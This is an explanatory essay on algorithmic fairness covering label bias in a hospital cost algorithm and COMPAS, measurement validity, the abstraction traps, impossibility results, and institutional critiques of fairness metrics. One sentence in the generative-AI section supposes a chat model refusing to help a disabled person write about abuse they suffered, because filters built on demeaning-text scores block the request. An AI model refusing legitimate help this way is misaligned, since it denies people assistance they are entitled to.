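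The questions about values are more open to dispute than those about employment statistics, where a wrong answer is a factual mistake. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among management analysts, and the benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" and be marked wrong for a political opinion rather than for failing to notice that the groups differ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values, let them choose which sets to use, and advise against averaging the eight scores. Half of the sets deal specifically with the United States.

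They also tried instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences. Difference awareness rose, but contextual awareness fell, because the models began to distinguish between groups where they should not have.

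## The outcome a system is trained to predict

A fairness test depends on the label, even when testers know everyone's race and gender. The screen in the invented retailer example could pass such a test while reproducing unfair reviews. In a real case, American hospitals used predictions of what patients would cost to decide who needed extra care.

### Equal on cost, unequal on need

Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra nursing to patients with a high need for care. Groups A and B each have 100 such patients. Next year, 80 of those in group A will have high medical costs, but only 50 of those in group B will, because people in group B find it harder to get treatment. No patient with low need will have high costs. The clinic selects patients using a model that predicts high costs perfectly.

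| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-need patients | 100 | 100 |
| High-cost patients, all selected | 80 | 50 |
| True positive rate, judged by cost | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by cost | 0% | 0% |
| Share of high-need patients selected | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds on cost, so an engineer testing it against the cost labels would find no gap to mitigate. Yet it misses 20 high-need patients in group A and 50 in group B.

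A less accurate model would actually have a smaller gap. Suppose it selects a share t of high-cost patients and a share f of everyone else, with the same t and f in both groups, and that need affects its choices only through cost. If c is the share of a group's high-need patients who have high costs, then

share of high-need patients selected = t × c + f × (1 − c)

With t at 80% and f at 10%, the model selects 66% of high-need patients in group A and 45% in group B, a gap of 21 points, compared with 30 for the perfect model. The gap equals (t − f) × (0.8 − 0.5), so it grows as the model gets better at predicting cost.

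Calibration has the same weakness. It does not explicitly forbid a classifier from preserving a bias in the recorded outcome, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in a widely used commercial program. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

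Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, its target and the patients' medical records. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white and no other race. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical costs for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

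The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If a score is equally informative about an outcome Y for both groups, then

E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, white]

where E means the average. They checked this first with cost as Y, and it roughly held. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. With health as Y, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way, with more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

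The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why, but they suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients also contribute.

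To estimate the effect of the health gap, they simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the size of the disparity, and no retrained model achieved it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

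| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending. The share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because these models had to predict health in advance without knowing anyone's race, while the simulation used patients' actual conditions and exchanged patients by race.

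Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### A technical repair, after a question about the target

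Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable" without a new statistical technique for fairness.

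Engineers fixed most of the measured problem by replacing one column of training data with another. This is ordinary bias mitigation, and it counts against the view that technical work cannot change what a system is trained to predict. But the usual methods would have had little to correct if applied to the original labels, because the scores were already close to calibrated on cost. The researchers found the problem by asking what cost stood for and comparing it with a separate record of patients' health. The case therefore supports the critics more on how to find such a fault than on whether engineers can repair it.

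The fault was also easy to miss. The programme existed partly to save money, and an industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Sicker patients do tend to cost more, so checking only whether cost was related to health would not have revealed the fault.

The new target should be questioned in the same way as the old one. A chronic condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If doctors therefore missed more of their illnesses, a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their need. Hospitals also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from care management, and benefit is harder to predict than illness. A better target also does not change the unequal access to treatment that made cost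 misleading.

### Measurement and its errors

Social scientists have long experience with proxies because they study things like ideology and social class that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) propose that machine-learning researchers borrow a method from the social sciences called measurement modelling. It separates a construct, the thing researchers want to measure, from its operationalization, the procedure for measuring it with things people can observe. In the hospital case, need is the construct and next year's cost is the operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the two.

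Even a good procedure produces errors. If h is a person's true height, one measurement of it is

ĥ = h + ε

where ε is the error. When someone uses a ruler carefully, the errors are usually small and as often too high as too low, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Heights on dating websites are different. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles will not remove that error, because it is related to gender.

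Jacobs and Wallach apply this to COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated. Its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are mistaken. If each person commits at most one new offence and police make no mistaken arrests, then

P(re-arrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest | reoffence)

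A model trained on arrests estimates the left-hand side. It ranks people correctly by reoffending only if the last term is similar for everyone.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often violent offenses lead to arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 American states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. If a person in each city had a 40% chance of committing a simple assault, their chances of arrest would be 10.4% in Memphis and 21.6% in Nashville. A perfect predictor of re-arrest would therefore rate the Nashville resident about twice as risky, even though both were equally likely to offend.

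In these records of violent crime, police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for simple assault (57% compared with 43%) and robbery (36% compared with 19%). The gaps for murder and rape were small. This differs from the pattern that critics of arrest data usually describe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that using arrests builds racist policing into the scores, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences.

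Much of the difference came from geography. In Memphis, police identified 89% of offenders as Black and made few arrests, but they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Police may put less effort into violence against Black victims, and communities with a history of police mistreatment may be less willing to cooperate with investigations. The records omit unreported crimes and mostly count Hispanic people as white.

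A proxy can therefore overstate one group's offending for some crimes and understate it for others. Adjusting everyone's arrest record by a single factor for race would make some of these errors worse.

### Testing a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach set out tests of reliability, which is whether a measurement gives consistent results, and construct validity, which is whether it captures what people say it captures. They treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. The table's rows on face, content, convergent and consequential validity follow their own analysis of COMPAS, and the other rows apply their definitions to the same case.

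| Property | Question | Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | If the construct stays the same, does the measurement? | A person who commits one assault a year may face arrest one year and not the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since arrests often follow crimes |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because it omits crimes without arrests and includes false arrests |
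| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | It agrees with other arrest-based tools, which share its faults |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs? | Yes, it partly measures local policing |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the model nor the label? | It should predict, for instance, whether victims later name the person |
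| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | If offending declines with age, re-arrest should too |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Courts may treat people more harshly because of how police work where they live |

Content validity requires developers to say which understanding of the construct they mean, choose observations that belong to it, and combine those observations sensibly. The COMPAS definition counts any misdemeanour or felony arrest, which may suit a court that cares about all lawbreaking but not one that cares about violence.

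Some of these tests resemble ordinary model checks but are stricter. Engineers routinely check that a model predicts outcomes in data it has not seen. For a re-arrest model, those outcomes are more arrests, so the check cannot show whether arrests reflect crimes. Agreement between two risk tools cannot show this either if both learned from police records.

Checking a measure's reliability can expose a fault without any theory of bias. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably measuring something else.

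### Values in the dispute over COMPAS

Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. They argue that researchers who seem to disagree about formulas often disagree about values. ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of re-arrest for both groups.

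Both statements can be true at once. Suppose police re-arrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool rates 50 people in A as high risk, 40 of them correctly, and 30 people in B, 24 of them correctly. A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in each group. But among people whom police do not re-arrest, the tool wrongly flags 10 of 50 in A, or 20%, and 6 of 70 in B, or about 9%. The general relation follows from the definitions:

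false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of a group that police re-arrest, v is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and t is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must differ.

Someone has to choose between a rating that means the same thing for every defendant and errors that fall equally on both groups, because no calculation can make that choice. Jacobs and Wallach object that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people it affects. They make a similar argument about individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. Comparing individual fairness with group fairness raises the question of how much each individual's experience should count, and people will also dispute how to define "similar".

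They are right about the choice, but part of the dispute over COMPAS is about facts. The conflict arises because p, the share of people whom police re-arrest, differs between the groups. If the groups reoffend at the same rate and differ only in arrests, the formula no longer forces a choice when v, t and p are defined by reoffending instead of re-arrest. So researchers need to know how well arrests measure crime before they can tell how much of the conflict would remain.

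The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy. Critics argue that the constraints endanger the public by making risk predictions less accurate. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that these critics measure errors against re-arrest, so any bias in arrests distorts the estimated loss of accuracy. Using causal methods on COMPAS data, they also find that common models amplify the racial bias already in it. They argue that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters and can even improve the prediction of violent crime.

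Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right to object to the usual accounting, because a drop in accuracy against a wrong label may be an improvement. The stronger claim is harder to establish, since they themselves write that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. Arrests for violence would be an imperfect check, because Fogliato and colleagues found uneven arrest rates. Victims' reports are another partial check, and the racial make-up of violent offenders in those reports roughly matches the arrest figures.

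### Measuring what a chat model produces

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to evaluate because there is often no single outcome, such as an arrest or a medical bill, to compare its output with. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating such systems is a problem of social-science measurement. They distinguish four things that researchers often treat as one: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements.

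The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research from fields like social psychology and sociolinguistics to list patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. An answer's score is the number of times these patterns occur, so an answer with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3. The evaluators settle all this before they decide who will do the counting, write instructions for the counters, and choose which of the model's answers to examine.

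Separating these steps lets people without technical training challenge the definition. A disabled person might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which can be demeaning even though it sounds like praise. A programmer checking the instrument might find a different fault, such as a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. The two faults need separate fixes, since neither fixing the bug nor giving better instructions to the people doing the counting would correct the list.

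The validity tests apply here too. To check discriminant validity, evaluators could compare the scores with a measure of hostile language. The two should be related, but if they are nearly identical, the instrument may only be detecting hostility. Consequential validity covers what developers do with the scores. If developers use the scores to block demeaning text, the model might refuse to help a disabled person write about abuse they have suffered.

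Wallach and colleagues criticize StereoSet, the benchmark used in the earlier spillover experiments, for building its test directly from a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who wrote its examples had to decide for themselves what counts as a stereotype, including whether a true generalization about a group can be one. A model's stereotype score therefore mixes different ideas of what a stereotype is.

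Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators who think existing benchmarks work well enough, and who say they already think about their assumptions, should find it easy to write those assumptions down, which would let other people examine them. This is a reasonable argument for the method, but their paper does not test whether evaluators who use it build better benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues also caution that better measurements will not necessarily improve how companies build or use AI.

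Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, concentrate on the definition of unfairness. They ask evaluators to specify the harm or benefit at stake (b), the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect it (s), and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference (d). A system is fair if, for any two groups s and s′ and every level of d,

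F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. Applied to the clinic, with selection as the benefit and group as the arbitrary factor, the formula makes the disagreement easy to see. If cost is the decisive factor, the perfect cost model is fair, because it selects every high-cost patient in both groups. If need is the decisive factor, the same model is unfair, because it selects 80% of high-need patients in one group and 50% in the other.

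Truong and colleagues use this scheme to examine three published measures of stereotyping in generated text. One counts words that set a marginalized group apart from a dominant one. Another compares how positive the text is when only the person's group changes in the prompt, and the third scores words for emotions such as fear and joy. All three are presented as measuring the same harm, but their scales are not comparable, and none includes a threshold for when a difference becomes a problem. The measure of positive tone can also miss patronizing praise.

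None of the three measures allows for morally decisive factors. If a model writes about an exhausted janitor and a relaxed office worker, the emotion measure counts the difference as bias, even though it might reflect real differences in hours and pay. Evaluators have to decide which differences are legitimate, which can be hard. For example, a paid subscription may justify better service, but it also excludes poorer users. Truong and colleagues' scheme does not settle such disputes, but it requires evaluators to state a position that the existing measures leave implicit.

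### A valid measure of the wrong construct

Measurement theory can show that cost is a poor measure of need, but it gives much less reason to criticize a hospital that says it wants to predict cost. The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so it would pass most of the tests in the table as a measure of future spending. The manufacturer had a reason to change the target because the program's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

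*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer who measures employees' quality by their past salaries. This would carry existing pay gaps into new decisions, and the measurement approach can identify the mismatch because salary and quality are different things. But suppose a retailer wants to avoid hiring anyone likely to join a union, and builds a model that predicts this accurately, with equal error rates for men and women. The model measures exactly what the retailer intends. Most people who object to it would object to that intention, and measuring more accurately would make the problem worse.

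Consequential validity is meant to cover such cases. Jacobs and Wallach hold that people should not use a measurement in a setting where it would compromise values they wish to uphold. On that view, the union model fails a test of validity even though it is accurate. Somebody must still decide whose values count and which consequences are acceptable, including whether anyone should make the prediction at all. Truong and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method. For a system that generates sexually explicit images of individuals, for example, they consider it inappropriate even to measure whether the system treats groups equally.

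## The purpose of a system and the setting in which it is used

A training file does not record the purpose of a system, such as the retailer's wish to screen out future union members, or the setting in which the system is used. In that setting, a recruiter or judge uses the score to decide whether to reject an applicant or jail a defendant, under rules that other people wrote.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues trace this omission to abstraction, a habit that computer science students learn at the start of their training. Abstraction means describing a program only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. It lets the same classification method serve a bank, a shop and a court. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to whole systems such as employment or criminal justice, so engineers who look for it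 in the tool alone make an "abstraction error". The paper describes five ways of making this error, which it calls traps.

### Five traps

Engineers fall into the framing trap when they test only part of the system that makes the decision. A pretrial risk tool, for example, estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial, and a judge then decides whether to release the person. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and so satisfies demographic parity. If judges follow every such recommendation in group A but overrule a quarter of them in group B, and release nobody else, they free 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

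*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes a study by Megan Stevenson, which found that risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, releases rose about equally for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the cause, which was how differently judges responded to them.

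The portability trap arises when a system built for one setting is reused in another. In a CV screen, a false negative ends an applicant's chances, while a false positive only leads to one extra interview. In a bail hearing, a false positive can keep someone in jail. A software module that equalizes false negative rates therefore addresses the more harmful error in hiring but not in court, though it may be labeled "fair" in both. Selbst and colleagues compare this to light bulbs and generators developed in France that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

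The "80% rule" of the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law illustrates the formalism trap. If the retailer interviews 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, below the guideline's 80%. Researchers have turned this rule into a fairness metric, which the retailer fails. In law, a low ratio is only the first step. The retailer can reply that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicants can then try to show that the retailer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. The metric leaves out both of these later steps. Selbst and colleagues add that people argue about what fairness is and change their minds over time, so writing one definition into code means taking a side.

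A new tool can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which is called the ripple effect trap. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire, and one of its questions was how many of the defendant's friends had an arrest record. Defendants who guess how the answer affects their score have a reason to lie, and if they do, a model built for honest answers will score them inaccurately. Judges who see a risk score in every case may also come to give more weight to keeping dangerous people locked up. The score bears mainly on that aim, but criminal punishment has at least seven recognized aims, including rehabilitation and retribution.

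The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be a technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could buy a risk assessment tool, but it could also release everyone who faces only non-violent charges, which requires no prediction. Researchers who start from the tool never compare the two options. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest considering the traps in reverse order, beginning with whether to build anything.

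Selbst and colleagues do not expect engineers to model a whole society, since that would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They ask engineers to include at least one social element in the model, such as the judge, and to state plainly what they left out. The advice is easy to follow for framing but harder for ripple effects, which may not appear until people have used a tool for years, though they recommend pilot studies to catch some of them early. They support their case with examples and with theories from the sociology of technology, but they do not test whether teams that follow the advice build fairer systems.

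### Why the metrics conflict

One side in the COMPAS dispute wanted equal false positive rates for both groups, and the other wanted high-risk ratings to mean the same in both groups. These demands conflict, as their definitions show in a few steps.

Suppose a group has N defendants and police re-arrest a share p of them, which is the group's base rate. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of re-arrested people whom the tool did not rate as high risk. The number of correct high-risk ratings is therefore

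correct ratings = (1 − FNR) × p × N

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all high-risk ratings that are correct. If PPV is 0.6, there are four false ratings for every six correct ones. In general,

false ratings = correct ratings × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false ratings divided by the (1 − p) × N people whom police did not re-arrest. The N cancels, which leaves

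FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 defendants, and suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Re-arrested | 500 | 300 |
| High risk, re-arrested | 300 | 180 |
| High risk, not re-arrested | 200 | 120 |
| Not re-arrested, in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

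Among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. Engineers could equalize the error rates by giving 160 more people in group B a false high-risk rating. But a high-risk rating would then be right only 39% of the time in group B, compared with 60% in group A.

Under the formula, the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 1, because the false positive rate is then zero for any base rate. But with unequal base rates, if low-risk ratings must also mean the same in both groups, the tool has to be perfect, because it must catch every re-arrest as well.

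The result proves that an imperfect tool that makes some false positives cannot equalize PPV, FNR and FPR across groups with different base rates. It gives no reason to prefer one of the three measures. The choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake, as the contrast between hiring and bail shows. The result also takes the base rates as given, although arrests are a doubtful measure of crime, and it assumes that only the rating can be changed.

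Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects that last assumption. A perfect tool would rate 500 people in group A and 300 in group B as high risk, make no errors, and satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If judges jailed everyone rated high risk, they would jail half of group A and 30% of group B. Green holds that Black Americans really are at higher risk of committing crimes, even apart from any bias in arrest records, because past and present discrimination has created the conditions that lead to crime. A perfect tool would then help courts punish people for conditions that discrimination produced. This criticism is harder to answer than a complaint about bad data, because better data would not help.

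Green's alternative borrows from philosophers and legal scholars who faced similar dilemmas over equality. American universities, for instance, keep arguing about whether to judge all applicants by one standard or give some of them special treatment. The dispute would matter less if schools were more equal, or if people could live comfortably without a degree. The same reasoning leads to two kinds of bail reform, one before the decision and one after it.

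The "relational response" reduces the disparity that feeds into the decision. If better access to education, welfare and housing lowered group A's base rate from 0.5 to 0.4, its false positive rate would fall to 27%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 23 percentage points to 10. The "structural response" changes what happens to people who get an unfavourable rating. If a high-risk rating led to practical support instead of jail, the 200 people in group A wrongly rated high-risk would lose little. A false negative would then be the more serious error, because it would leave someone without help.

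Green cites evidence that pretrial detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to be employed later, and that it has no net effect on crime because it raises offending in the long run. Several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can also support such reforms. Some states, for example, use them to clear old criminal records faster.

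"Escaping" overstates what the two responses do. They make the choice between fairness metrics less important, but a judge deciding a case today faces unequal base rates and has to choose. Green still considers the metrics suitable when a disparity does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision will not make one worse.

### What influential papers say they value

Selbst and colleagues think engineers overlook these questions partly because computer science rewards methods that work anywhere. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) presents evidence on what the field rewards. Birhane and five colleagues collected 100 highly cited papers published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each one presented as desirable, such as speed or originality. They also noted how the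 papers justified their work, whether they mentioned possible harms, and what ties the researchers had to companies.

To check that the coding did not depend on who did it, two people coded 40% of the material. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people coding at random would agree half the time, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement in about 80% of cases. That is respectable for judgements of this kind, but the coding of many individual sentences is still open to dispute.

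The study identified 67 values. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalization (doing well on new data) and efficiency, with novelty in sixth place. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites an early version of the study, in which 87% of the papers endorsed performance. It adds that this preference reinforces itself, because researchers choose their next project partly by what the field rewarded in the last one.

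The values stated in a paper can differ from its writers' motives. Researchers who care about fairness may have little reason to discuss it in a paper about a faster training method. The most cited papers may also differ from ordinary ones, and the sample ends in 2019, before chat models transformed the field. The study is good evidence of the reasons researchers gave for valuing their work, but it doesn't show whether papers with other stated values lead to fairer systems. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to more of computer science by using software to find the values, but it covers only abstracts, which have even less room for reasons.

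### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote the textbook that contains *Classification*, which he calls "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He concludes in his essay that asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error", meaning that the question attributes fairness to the wrong kind of thing. Selbst and colleagues had said much the same in 2019. Narayanan also concludes that, in a decade of work, the algorithmic fairness movement did very little to prevent harm from automated decisions.

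Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still use COMPAS to jail people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Some philosophers and lawyers object that this treats defendants as risks to control instead of people responsible for their choices. Others object that defendants cannot understand or challenge the score. Narayanan does not say who is right about pretrial detention, but he argues that comparing error rates between groups cannot settle the question.

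Some research does address the question directly. As Narayanan describes, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers make it possible to compare two harms that otherwise have no common scale. On a simple version of this approach, detention is justified only if

chance of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of detention

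If people thought a month in jail was half as bad as being robbed, a court would need a chance of robbery above 50% to justify the detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Survey answers about imaginary crimes are open to dispute, and Narayanan accepts this about this kind of method. But the calculation applies to every defendant, so it would count against detention even if error rates were identical for both groups.

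Narayanan's second example is hiring. Vendors advertise that their screening tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knew in August 2025, none had let outsiders audit validity, meaning whether the scores predict anything about performance at work. A tool can easily pass a bias audit without being valid. Suppose the retailer tosses a coin to decide whether to invite each applicant. On average, it invites half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. It also makes the wrong decision for an average of 100 of the earlier 200 applicants.

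Narayanan suspects that some products are not much better than this. Journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, which assesses applicants from video. When they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording, the score rose sharply. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who design them. Fairness metrics do not detect this inequality, because they compare people assessed by the same system, and its designers are rarely among them.

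In other cases, he thinks the main fault is that people have no way to appeal. Several governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud using flawed data. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Avoiding the cost of human reviewers was a large part of the reason to automate.

Some disputes are political. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and reporters found that a white resident's chance of living in one was more than double a Black resident's. Narayanan considers that unjust but does not think a formula can determine how far one company must make up for centuries of segregation. He wants the public to decide such things and criticizes fairness researchers for putting too little effort into changing public opinion.

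He wants people to design the "algorithmic bureaucracy", by which he means the whole organization that sets goals, turns them into rules and decides individual cases, including any software it uses. The term covers companies as well as governments.

| | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and values | Officials work them out while making policy, often without stating them | Someone must state them explicitly |
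| Policy | Rules that give priority to certain categories of people | Trained models, programmed rules or both |
| Individual cases | Staff who deal with the public | Staff and software together |

The hardest problem is deciding what a system should aim for. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they find out what they value by choosing between actual policies. But a model needs a target before training begins. If officials can't supply one, engineers may pick whatever target is convenient. In Narayanan's example of organ transplants, the move to algorithms gave more weight to maximizing benefit and less to ideas of who deserves an organ, with little public debate.

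The last row matters because rules never anticipate every case. Judges who overrule a risk score often do so because the defendant is young, and they consider young people less to blame. A designer could treat these decisions as noise that makes the system less accurate, or as a sign that the score leaves out something courts care about. No fairness metric includes choices about how to spend money, either. A welfare office could spend part of its budget on a better model for finding the neediest applicants, or spend the same money on helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that the second option can do more good under certain conditions.

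In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair this essay with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. By their account, Mitchell thinks fair algorithms are a morally important aim, even though no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Shea (2026), reviewing the book for *Philosophy in Review*, finds that both essays reject the idea that fairness is merely a technical problem. He reports that, for Mitchell, fairness exists only in a context and "with respect to something". The two essays are therefore closer than the book's debate format suggests. Mitchell keeps fairer algorithms as a goal, while Narayanan would rather put the effort into the organizations that use them.

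Narayanan's argument is strongest where the practice itself is in doubt, as with detention, or where the product may not work. It is weaker as a general rule about where to look for faults. Even if only an institution can be fair or unfair, a model can be what makes it unfair, as with the hospital algorithm trained on cost.

### What technical work has changed

Narayanan lists cases in which the algorithm itself was discriminatory and its owner acted. Facebook introduced a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements. Amazon scrapped its biased recruiting tool. A British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it was flagging too many people from poorer areas. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, and considers such cases rare. Facebook's system is bias mitigation in the ordinary sense, whereas Amazon gave up on making its tool fair.

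Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) claimed much more for prediction in a study of bail decisions that Narayanan calls a landmark. They simulated what would happen if courts used an algorithm's predictions to choose whom to detain. With the same number of people in jail, crime fell by up to 24.7%. With the same amount of crime, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9%, and racial disparities fell too.

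Those figures come from a simulation in which the predictions determine the outcome. In Kentucky, judges decided for themselves how to respond to scores, and Green notes that risk tools have not reliably reduced crime in practice. Narayanan finds no fault with the argument, but points out that it doesn't settle how much liberty to give up for a given reduction in crime. The result is still important. If courts achieved only a quarter of the simulated reduction, about 105 of the 1,000 would avoid jail, and they would care little whether the improvement was called institutional or technical.

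Measurement can also be useful for reasons other than repairing the model. Abebe and colleagues (2020), whom Narayanan quotes, write that computing can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". This is partly because a single program's decisions are comparatively easy to count, whereas hundreds of judges or managers leave scattered and incomplete records of how they decide. Narayanan and his co-authors take the same view of fairness metrics in their textbook. They treat a metric as at best a diagnostic, a sign that something may be wrong with the wider system, and say that nobody should use it as a constraint to satisfy. In another chapter, *A broader view of discrimination*, they say that many kinds of intervention are necessary but only a small fraction are technical fixes.

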